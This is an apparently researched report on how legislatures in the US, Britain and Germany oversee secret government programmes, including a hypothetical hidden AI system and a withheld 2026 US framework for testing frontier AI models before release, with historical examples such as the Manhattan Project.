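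The U.S. Code also puts the inspector general under the secretary's direction for audits that need information on intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other serious national security matters, and lets the secretary prohibit them. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) found similar powers at the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Justice Department, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. The CIA director can halt inquiries to protect vital national interests, but must send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the CIA's inspector general may add comments.

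An agency head who wanted to keep the fourth system from Congress would therefore have good reason to avoid this power, because using it notifies Congress that something sensitive is under audit. The programme would be safer if the inspector general never heard of it or had nobody able to examine it. Just Security described many inspector general offices as understaffed, poorly managed and inclined to keep to narrow internal matters. In 2022 Congress asked Homeland Security's inspector general what training and investment its staff needed to understand AI governance, and Just Security found it unclear whether anyone had met those needs.

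#### Since the dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including the one at the Pentagon. A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight officials who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

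That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior military leaders that the inspector general process "has been weaponized" and announced changes to it. Around the same time, the White House budget office under Russell Vought withheld money from the council that coordinates and trains inspectors general across the government. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reported that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's recent moves to discourage whistleblowers and weaken watchdog offices.

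A later dispute involved Homeland Security. Mark Greenblatt's *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats* cites an NBC report that department officials had repeatedly threatened to shut down their inspector general's work and demanded a list of "every active audit, inspection, and criminal investigation". Greenblatt was one of the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025, so he has a personal stake in the question, and NBC's report does not establish how serious the threats were. Such a list would still help the managers of a concealed programme by showing them whether an auditor was close to finding it.

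Inspectors general still have their offices and legal rights of access, but they are less protected when an inquiry displeases the president or the agency head. Some senators wanted them to do more on secret programmes. The intelligence bill described in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would require the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence community to jointly review how agencies manage special access and controlled access programmes.

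### What the intelligence committees must hear

The president has the main duty to inform Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies expect to undertake. The president must also ensure that the committees promptly receive reports of any illegal intelligence activity. Under the same law, an activity does not need the committees' approval to begin.

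Agency heads also have a duty to inform the committees, but only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Agencies can cite this clause to justify leaving out details. However, none of the law's provisions authorise them to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. Congress and the executive have never fully settled how the two provisions fit together.

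What legislators are told also depends on which activities count as significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that each intelligence agency determines which of its activities are reportable under an internal directive, and should then normally notify the committees within 14 days of that decision. Examples of reportable matters include activities likely to have a major impact on foreign policy, activities the president specifically orders, and the deployment of new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. An agency could argue that a model still in testing has not been deployed. The examples are not exhaustive, so the committees could reply that a significant programme is reportable at any stage.

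If the agency adds secrecy by making the fourth system a controlled access programme, it loses most of this discretion, at least on paper. It must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and four congressional leaders before it sets the programme up. For programmes created since December 2024, it may not spend money until it has done so. The committees and leaders must receive a briefing on each programme at least twice a year and a list of its compartments every year. An agency must normally also give notice when it moves a capability to another programme, which makes a relabelled system harder to lose track of.

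### Covert action and smaller briefings

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets a separate procedure for covert action, which it defines as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the decision at once and produce the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise anything that violates a statute or approve an action after the fact.

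The president normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report it only to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the Speaker and minority leader of the House. The president must explain in writing why access is limited and give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to every committee member or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons. The law sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction. If the president gives no prior notice, the president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the statute does not define.

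Training a model inside the United States would not normally be covert action. Using the model to break into a foreign ministry's network and secretly alter policy there might be, and the agency would then need a presidential finding. Using it to hack a network to gather intelligence would not count as covert action, because the law excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence.

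The executive nevertheless sometimes briefs only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, known as the Gang of Four, on sensitive activities other than covert action. No statute or committee rule provides for these oral briefings, though the committees have reportedly accepted them. The 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* described restricted notifications "without any written record or notetaking".

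Officials have disagreed about which procedure a programme qualified for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *covert action* page, Dennis Blair told senators when he was the nominee for director of national intelligence that neither warrantless surveillance after 2001 nor the CIA's detention programme was covert action, so briefings on them should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, gave a conflicting account of the detention programme.

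### Special access programmes and the waived kind

The Pentagon reports separately to the armed services and appropriations committees. Under the U.S. Code, it may not start a special access programme until 30 days after it has notified these committees. The law also provides for yearly reports that describe each programme, its milestones and its past and expected costs. According to an editorial note in the Code, this yearly requirement ended on 31 December 2021, though a separate statute could have renewed it. The 30-day notice requirement does not have that end date.

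A programme is waived when the defence secretary decides that including certain information about it in a report would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the two defence appropriations subcommittees, at most twelve people. As written, the waiver covers the contents of reports and does not remove the 30-day notice. But a notice can be brief, so most committee members might learn that a programme exists without learning that it concerns AI.

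Other agencies follow variations of the same system, as the table shows.

| Type of programme | Who in Congress must hear | When | Main way to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency's controlled access programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four leaders | Before it starts | The agency chooses how much detail to give |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Before it starts, with exceptions | Report only to the Gang of Eight |
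| Pentagon special access programme | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | Waive details for all but senior members |
| Special access programme of the nuclear weapons agency | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | Waive even the 30-day notice, with details to senior members |
| Secret programme not covered by other reporting laws | Four leaders | 30 days before it starts | Other members have no right to notice |

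The last row is the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which Congress passed in 2022. It applies to sensitive programmes anywhere in the federal government that fall outside the other reporting laws, including any that the president orders. A White House office could not lawfully run the fourth system as such a programme without telling the leaders of both parties in both chambers, or spend money on it before briefing them. Those four leaders may have little time for it and no specialist staff with access.

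Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, covers a less formal way of restricting access to Pentagon programmes and applies similar reporting rules. In 2021 Congress amended it to bar the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction.

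Classified work outside a compartment has no equivalent 30-day rule, and military operations often have looser notice rules. The Congressional Research Service says advance notice is not typical for sensitive military activities that support a larger operation. Members of Congress have complained that the Pentagon avoids the intelligence committees by overusing the label "operational preparation of the environment", which covers preparatory work in places where troops might fight. If the military tested the fourth system's hacking ability in preparation for a future campaign, which committee heard about it could depend on the label the military chose.

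### Money and classified annexes

Every programme needs money, and Congress has more power over funding than over anything else. The law allows an intelligence agency to spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress has specifically authorised that spending or the agency has followed one of a few notification procedures. It may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

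The details of the national intelligence budget request are secret, and for fiscal year 2026 only the total, $81.9 billion, was public. The Senate committee put its spending recommendations in a classified annex, which includes a schedule of authorisations that the committee says has the legal status of public law once the bill passes. The annex goes to the appropriations committees and the president, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. Senators who read it have to know what to look for, usually without help from their personal staff.

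The Federation of American Scientists argues that these annexes are secret law in the strict sense, because they create programmes and impose requirements that the public cannot see. ODNI has rejected that description. Congress has used annexes to direct secret programmes. Senator Dianne Feinstein inserted a classified provision to discourage the Obama administration from moving the CIA's drone programme to the Pentagon. In 2003 Congress publicly ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching bulk data, but a classified annex allowed parts of the research to continue for foreign intelligence. Anyone who read only the public law could have thought that Congress had stopped all of the research.

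A small AI programme could also be hard to spot in a classified schedule. If the fourth system's computers and forty staff cost $20 million a year, which is an assumed but plausible figure, they would be about one part in 4,000 of the intelligence request. The agency could accurately describe the work as data analysis and include it in a much larger item. Training a frontier model from scratch would cost far more, so the appropriations committees would be more likely to notice it.

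### Why a briefing may not allow a check

Suppose the fourth system's managers do brief the eight leaders. They say that the system helps analysts find foreign agents, that a team inside the agency has tested it, and that it performed safely. To check this, a leader would need to know what the testers tried, how often the system failed, and whether the tested version was the one in use. Someone independent would then need access to the model to repeat some of the tests. The leader cannot get any of this from an hour's conversation, and if nobody may take notes, cannot easily compare one year's account with the next.

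Secrecy also prevents a briefed leader from asking for help. After a 2003 briefing on warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not fully evaluate the activity. Each chamber's intelligence committee has only a few dozen cleared professional staff to oversee everything the intelligence agencies do. Deeks finds that committees have persistently struggled to understand technically complex programmes, even when they gained access to them.

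Members of Congress who are briefed on a secret programme can object in private, press for a wider briefing or try to cut its funding, but they have few ways to act openly. The law also requires the intelligence committees to alert their full chamber to matters that need its attention, using procedures that protect classified information. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a member who reveals secrets this way may lose access to classified information and a committee seat.

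### What Congress can do when it insists

Defenders of the system reply that the committees can get far more than a briefing. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, delay nominations and refuse funding, and agencies that want next year's budget have good reason to cooperate. The 2013 release of the legal opinions fits this account, since the administration gave way while the Senate was deciding on a nomination.

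The best evidence that legislators can check what they are told about secret programmes is the Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention after 2001. Its staff examined more than six million pages of agency records, which revealed more than any briefing could have, and published a long, partly redacted summary in 2014. The study concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the Justice Department and its own inspector general. But it began in 2009, after the programme had ended, and took years of work.

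It is harder to establish whether the committees learn of most secret programmes. Because of the reporting laws and annual budget reviews, they probably hear of most large ones, but outsiders cannot count the ones they missed. At least one case became public because a committee complained. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* describes an intelligence committee that was "deeply troubled" to find it had not been told of a covert action. It was unclear whether the failure was deliberate. In response, the committee proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action programme at least once every three years, which suggests that it did not want to rely only on the agency's reports.

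### The limits on Congress's auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could supply some of the staff and technical skill that the committees lack. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* gives the GAO a broad right to information about agencies' activities and finances, except for certain confidential spending. Agencies have long disputed how far this right extends to intelligence matters.

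Congress asked the director of national intelligence for a written policy on GAO's access to intelligence information. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) tells agencies to cooperate and not to refuse requests categorically. But it also says that when GAO reviews core intelligence activities, agencies should generally withhold information that the intelligence committees oversee. Core activities include collection operations, analytical techniques and intelligence funding. Agencies may not give GAO information about covert action or about sources and methods. An AI system that searches intelligence files would probably count as an analytical technique, so GAO auditors could more easily examine how the agency buys computers than whether the system works as claimed.

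The secrecy lawyer Kel McClanahan (2023), testifying to a Senate subcommittee, quoted the GAO's earlier complaint that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" its work for the intelligence committees, and described the 2011 directive as a reluctant admission that the office had some authority. The committees can still push for a review themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the classified annex for fiscal year 2014 ordered the development of a specific GAO review to strengthen intelligence oversight.

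### Britain and Germany

The Intelligence and Security Committee, Britain's main parliamentary overseer of the intelligence agencies, has nine members drawn from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own members. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee examines the spending, policy and administration of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It can examine past operations of significant national interest, but ongoing ones only if the prime minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. Agency heads cannot refuse it material on their own authority, but a secretary of state can.

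The committee's dependence on the government has affected its work. It ended an inquiry into the treatment of detainees in 2018 because the government would not let it question some of the officers involved. It must also send its reports to the prime minister before publication. Its report on Russia reached Downing Street in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020. In 2025 the committee complained publicly that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, one of the bodies it oversees. Its remit over other departments depends on an agreed list, so a secret AI unit in an unlisted department could escape its oversight.

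Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel has stronger formal rights. The constitution guarantees the panel's existence, and the Bundestag elects it from among its own members. It can demand files and data, question intelligence staff and visit the services' premises. The government may refuse only on limited grounds, such as protecting sources or the core of its own decision-making, and it must give the panel its reasons. Two-thirds of the members can take a dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court. Since 2016 the panel has also had a permanent representative who can investigate on its behalf, with a dedicated staff in the Bundestag administration. A separate parliamentary committee approves the services' secret budgets.

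The panel has its own weaknesses. Its members generally may not tell other members of the Bundestag what they learn, although two-thirds of them can agree to publish an assessment. A majority of the Bundestag must elect each member, so it can keep parties off the panel, and it has rejected candidates from the far-right Alternative for Germany since 2022. The panel also missed the foreign intelligence service's questionable surveillance of allies until 2015, which helped prompt the 2016 reforms.

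For the fourth system, the difference between German and British oversight would depend partly on who ran it. The German panel could send its staff to inspect the files if the domestic intelligence service had built the system, but the British committee might have to wait for a minister's consent if MI5 treated it as part of an ongoing operation. If an ordinary police force had built it, neither body would have clear authority to inspect it, because the German panel covers only the three federal intelligence services and the British committee does not oversee routine policing.

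## The unpublished American framework for testing AI models

Since August 2026 the US government has had a framework for reviewing companies' most capable AI models before release, which it refuses to publish. Officials have shown the framework to selected AI companies, but critics claim that Congress has not seen it. This is a documented case of a government withholding its testing criteria and results, not evidence of a concealed violation. The administration announced the framework, companies take part voluntarily, and nobody has shown that an agency broke a testing rule. The framework deals with models that companies plan to release, so it would not cover a system like the invented ministry's. It does show how much outsiders can learn about secret testing when they already know what to ask for.

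### What Executive Order 14409 says

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is about cyber defence. Section 3, on frontier models, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things.

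One was a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests whose details stay secret. It measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser and others. The order mentions only cyber abilities for this threshold, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not qualify on this wording.

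The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get a covered model early. The company can also help the government choose those partners.

The access period matters more than the benchmark for the question of hidden government AI, because it lets agencies use a frontier model that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, but does not specify them. The framework may forbid intelligence agencies from using the model in an operation or keeping a copy, but outsiders cannot check. Nothing public suggests that any agency has done either.

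Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and the government has other powers over AI companies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued over the framework. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department used one of these other powers ten days after the order, when it sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The directive relied on an export-control power that the government had never used on an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A company deciding that summer whether to volunteer its next model would have had this in mind.

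The order does not require agencies to report to Congress and gives the GAO no role. Hickok (2026) objected to both omissions within weeks, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. She added that nobody could obtain the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. An executive order cannot override the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which is a statute, but the government's later response to such a request largely supported her claim.

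### How the testing centre stopped publishing

Before the order, the main public source of information on government tests of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Companies let it test models before release, and it published some of its findings. In May 2026, for example, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

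On 5 May the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deploying them. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from its website, and the department did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

A June Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributed the deletion to instructions from White House officials. It also reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, though CAISI continued to test models internally. The report relied on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the instruction to stop publishing as part of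 a contest over who would control model testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that published findings help the whole field, and cited CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which let American businesses avoid them.

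The only source Budd cited for the instruction was the Wall Street Journal article, though he may have known more than he could put in an unclassified letter. A senator without his committee seat would have had little except the article, so news of a change inside a federal testing body reached the legislature through officials talking to a reporter.

### A framework shared with companies

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but declined to describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies.

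Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises reporting by the news site Axios, which relied on people briefed on White House meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed-source models whose advanced abilities might endanger national security, but it defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open-source models. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, the company restricts its employees' use of it, and officials from several parts of the administration test it.

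If that account is right, fewer company employees would be able to notice an agency misusing the model. But an inspector general who knew that the access logs existed would have something specific to ask for.

The leaks did not reveal who takes part. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive".

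State legislators didn't know what the framework contained either. Protect Democracy's motion included a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator, and argued that the state's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

### The lawsuit and the October refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records showing the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the same records about GOLD EAGLE. The White House had set up this clearing house for software vulnerabilities in July under the same order. One of the agencies, Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked a federal court to order the records released by the end of the month.

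In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's account of its own case, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses, without oversight from Congress, which companies can release their products and which customers get early access. Protect Democracy alleges in its complaint that Congress has not seen the rules, but the group is poorly placed to know, because a closed briefing for the intelligence committees or a few congressional leaders would leave no public trace.

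The suit seemed to work at first. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the government had sent 132 pages of records, though he thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". That month the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

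On 30 October Cairncross's office wrote, on behalf of all four agencies, that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would withhold every page. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details. Bot Mutiny is a small news site, but it based its article on the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy has posted.

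In such cases the government gives the other side a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents, so that a judge can assess the refusal. The table summarises the index in this case.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; protection under another statute; privileged government communications |
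| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming cleared trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security; protection under another statute; confidential business information |

The government refused to release any of the records, but the index confirms the framework's title, date and length. It also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is a draft order containing discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel. If that discussion contains the government's legal reasoning, Congress cannot read it in the public record.

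The national security claim seems to conflict with what the White House official said in August, because that FOIA exemption covers only properly classified information and the official had called the framework unclassified. Both statements could have been true when made, since American rules let an agency classify a document after someone requests it, under certain conditions. The official may also have been speaking imprecisely. The strength of the privilege claim depends on which privilege the government means. The one for internal deliberations generally protects drafts and advice, so it would be a weak basis for withholding a final policy that officials have already discussed with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November.

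The statute cited for the framework and the messages, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives Congress some leverage. Its protections for companies that share information were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Legislators could have demanded to see the programme's terms in return for an extension, but only if they knew that the programme depended on the law. In this case, an official had told them so publicly.

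### Reasons for secrecy, and objections

The strongest reason for secrecy applies to the tests themselves. If a hostile state learned which hacking techniques the benchmark covers, it could work out which ones the government cannot detect. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts this point. According to Hale, the White House has also argued that the tests may contain classified information. The government says the list of trusted partners is secret because it derives from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Publishing it could also show thieves where to find a copy of a powerful hacking tool.

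None of this obviously justifies hiding the procedure. Protect Democracy says it wants only the rules, such as how the government chooses partners and what participants agree to, and not the classified benchmark or its thresholds. The government could disclose what happens when a model performs alarmingly and still keep the test questions secret. CAISI's earlier reports suggest agencies can safely publish some results too, although a summary of a Chinese model's weaknesses is less sensitive than a full account of what an unreleased American model can break into.

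The news site Semafor took the calmer view that there was little yet to hide. The index partly supports this, since a seven-page framework with loosely defined terms may not contain much. But the government has told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and a nearly empty document seems unlikely to do that.

Other critics care more about the law than the tests, and their objections would apply even if the tests were competent and the officials honest. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that wrote to the White House asking for the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Protect Democracy adds that courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and that a company that is refused early access cannot tell whether officials applied a rule or favoured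 a rival.

### What a briefed senator disclosed

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, spoke publicly about a classified test of Anthropic's Mythos. He spoke on 11 June, two days after the Wall Street Journal reported the instruction to CAISI, and an official then corrected his account to the Associated Press.

The episode shows that a member of the Gang of Eight, such as Warner, can learn of a particular test and reveal its existence, at least when the executive does not object or the member accepts the risk. But other senators had only his remark and an unnamed official's correction. Without the test report, they could not tell which was accurate, and Warner could not settle it by publishing classified evidence.

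Warner has also proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That would stop companies from opting out, but the review could be just as secret.

### The September accord and the centre's new position

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor and make a board committee responsible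 for the results.

Unlike the testing framework, the accord is public and covers training. But the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires sending them to Congress or publishing them. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and contains no commitments about AI that the government develops. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, attended the White House meeting, so at least one congressional leader could question the signatories in person.

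Meanwhile, three senior officials at CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reportedly due to move to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a 12 October report by The Information, said they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The report also said that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre, so the change had begun well before anyone announced it.

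In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had no permanent director, was still not publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

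Informal reporting lines are hard for Congress to track. When the commerce secretary formally transfers an office, legislators can request the order, and a budget line usually changes. But if staff start taking their results to the White House first, there may be no document to request, and an adviser could hold back an unwelcome finding without putting the instruction in writing.

### What an ordinary legislator could establish

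Suppose a member of Congress with no seat on a briefed committee had read everything public by early November 2026, including the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer on the order written for Congress. The member could have established:

- that the NSA director designates covered frontier models, using a classified test of cyber abilities;
- that companies may give the government up to 30 days' access, and that section 3 of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing;
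- that a seven-page framework dated 31 July exists, and on what grounds the government withholds it;
- that officials have cleared trusted partners since at least 25 June;
- that OpenAI submitted Astra for review, because its chief executive said so;
- that the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and that, according to unnamed sources, White House officials told it to;
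- what the six companies promised in the September accord.

The member could not have established:

- what score makes a model a covered frontier model, or which models have reached it;
- whether any model did badly in a review, and what officials did about it;
- who the trusted partners are, and whether they include a foreign government;
- what legal authority the administration relies on;
- what agencies may do with a model during the access period, and whether they must delete any copy afterwards;
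- whether the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight have read the framework;
- whether any agency puts its own secret AI systems through the same tests.

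## How long past secret state programmes stayed hidden

Five well-documented government programmes stayed hidden for three to fifteen years from people entitled to know about them. Insiders exposed two of them, defeat in war exposed another, and governments revealed the other two when they chose to. All five became public, so they don't show how many programmes have stayed secret.

| Programme | People and money | Rule broken or bypassed | Kept out | Who knew | Hidden for | What ended it |
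|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 125,000 people at its peak; about $2 billion | Congress's control of spending, bypassed with its leaders' consent | Nearly all of Congress; most of the workforce | The president, some officials and scientists, seven or eight legislators, Soviet spies | About 3 years | The government announced it after using the bomb, August 1945 |
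| Chevaline (Britain) | Probably thousands of people; £1 billion | Parliament's control of spending | Parliament, most of the cabinet | A few ministers, officials, contractors, the US government | About 7 years | A new government announced it, January 1980 |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | About 30,000 people; no reliable total cost | Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 | Other states, much of its own staff | Party leaders, the military, senior scientists | About 15 years | A director defected in 1989; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
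| Nuclear weapons programme (Iraq) | Several thousand people; probably billions of dollars | Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards agreement | International inspectors | The leadership and senior programme staff | About 10 years | Defeat in war and intrusive inspections, 1991 |
| Warrantless surveillance (United States) | About 3,000 people cleared by 2007; at least $146 million | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Most of Congress, most judges of the surveillance court | The White House, part of the NSA, a few lawyers, congressional leaders | About 4 years | Officials talked to the New York Times, December 2005 |

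### Money under ordinary headings

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was too large to hide from view. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret army report to show that 125,310 people worked on it at its peak in 1944. Construction at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State lost about a fifth of its workers in an average month. Allowing for this turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at more than 500,000 over five years.

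The War Department hid the purpose of the atomic bomb money more than the money itself. Robert Patterson, the department's under secretary, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that it drew on funds Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and on an account he supervised called "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how the Roosevelt administration got $800 million for the bomb under the same heading in 1944. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it would buy. Officials telephoned one senator an hour before his briefing and told him not to tell his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found that nobody had asked about the item.

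Many other members knew something was going on. Patterson wrote that they had heard about it from constituents, along with rumours of waste and expensive housing. He had told House subcommittees in closed session that a highly secret project needed the money, but declined to answer several questions. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending decided to visit Hanford, the War Department refused to allow it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

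Representative Albert Engel was harder to put off, and by February 1945 he was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that the best scientists and companies in the country supported it. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, with a handful of other congressmen. By then Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than Engel did, because it had received technical reports from Klaus Fuchs and other scientists inside the project.

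Information also leaked in the United States without exposing the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article about a mysterious closed town in New Mexico and named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later recalled seeing one of the members of Congress who had been briefed talking to a reporter. He took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not write about it. Wartime censorship and patriotism probably made such appeals more effective than they would be today.

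There was no testing rule for the project to break, and Congress had voted for money under headings broad enough to cover it. Congressional leaders also helped the administration avoid scrutiny. The project is therefore a poor example of an illegal programme, but it does show how a few leaders' consent can stand in for a legislature's.

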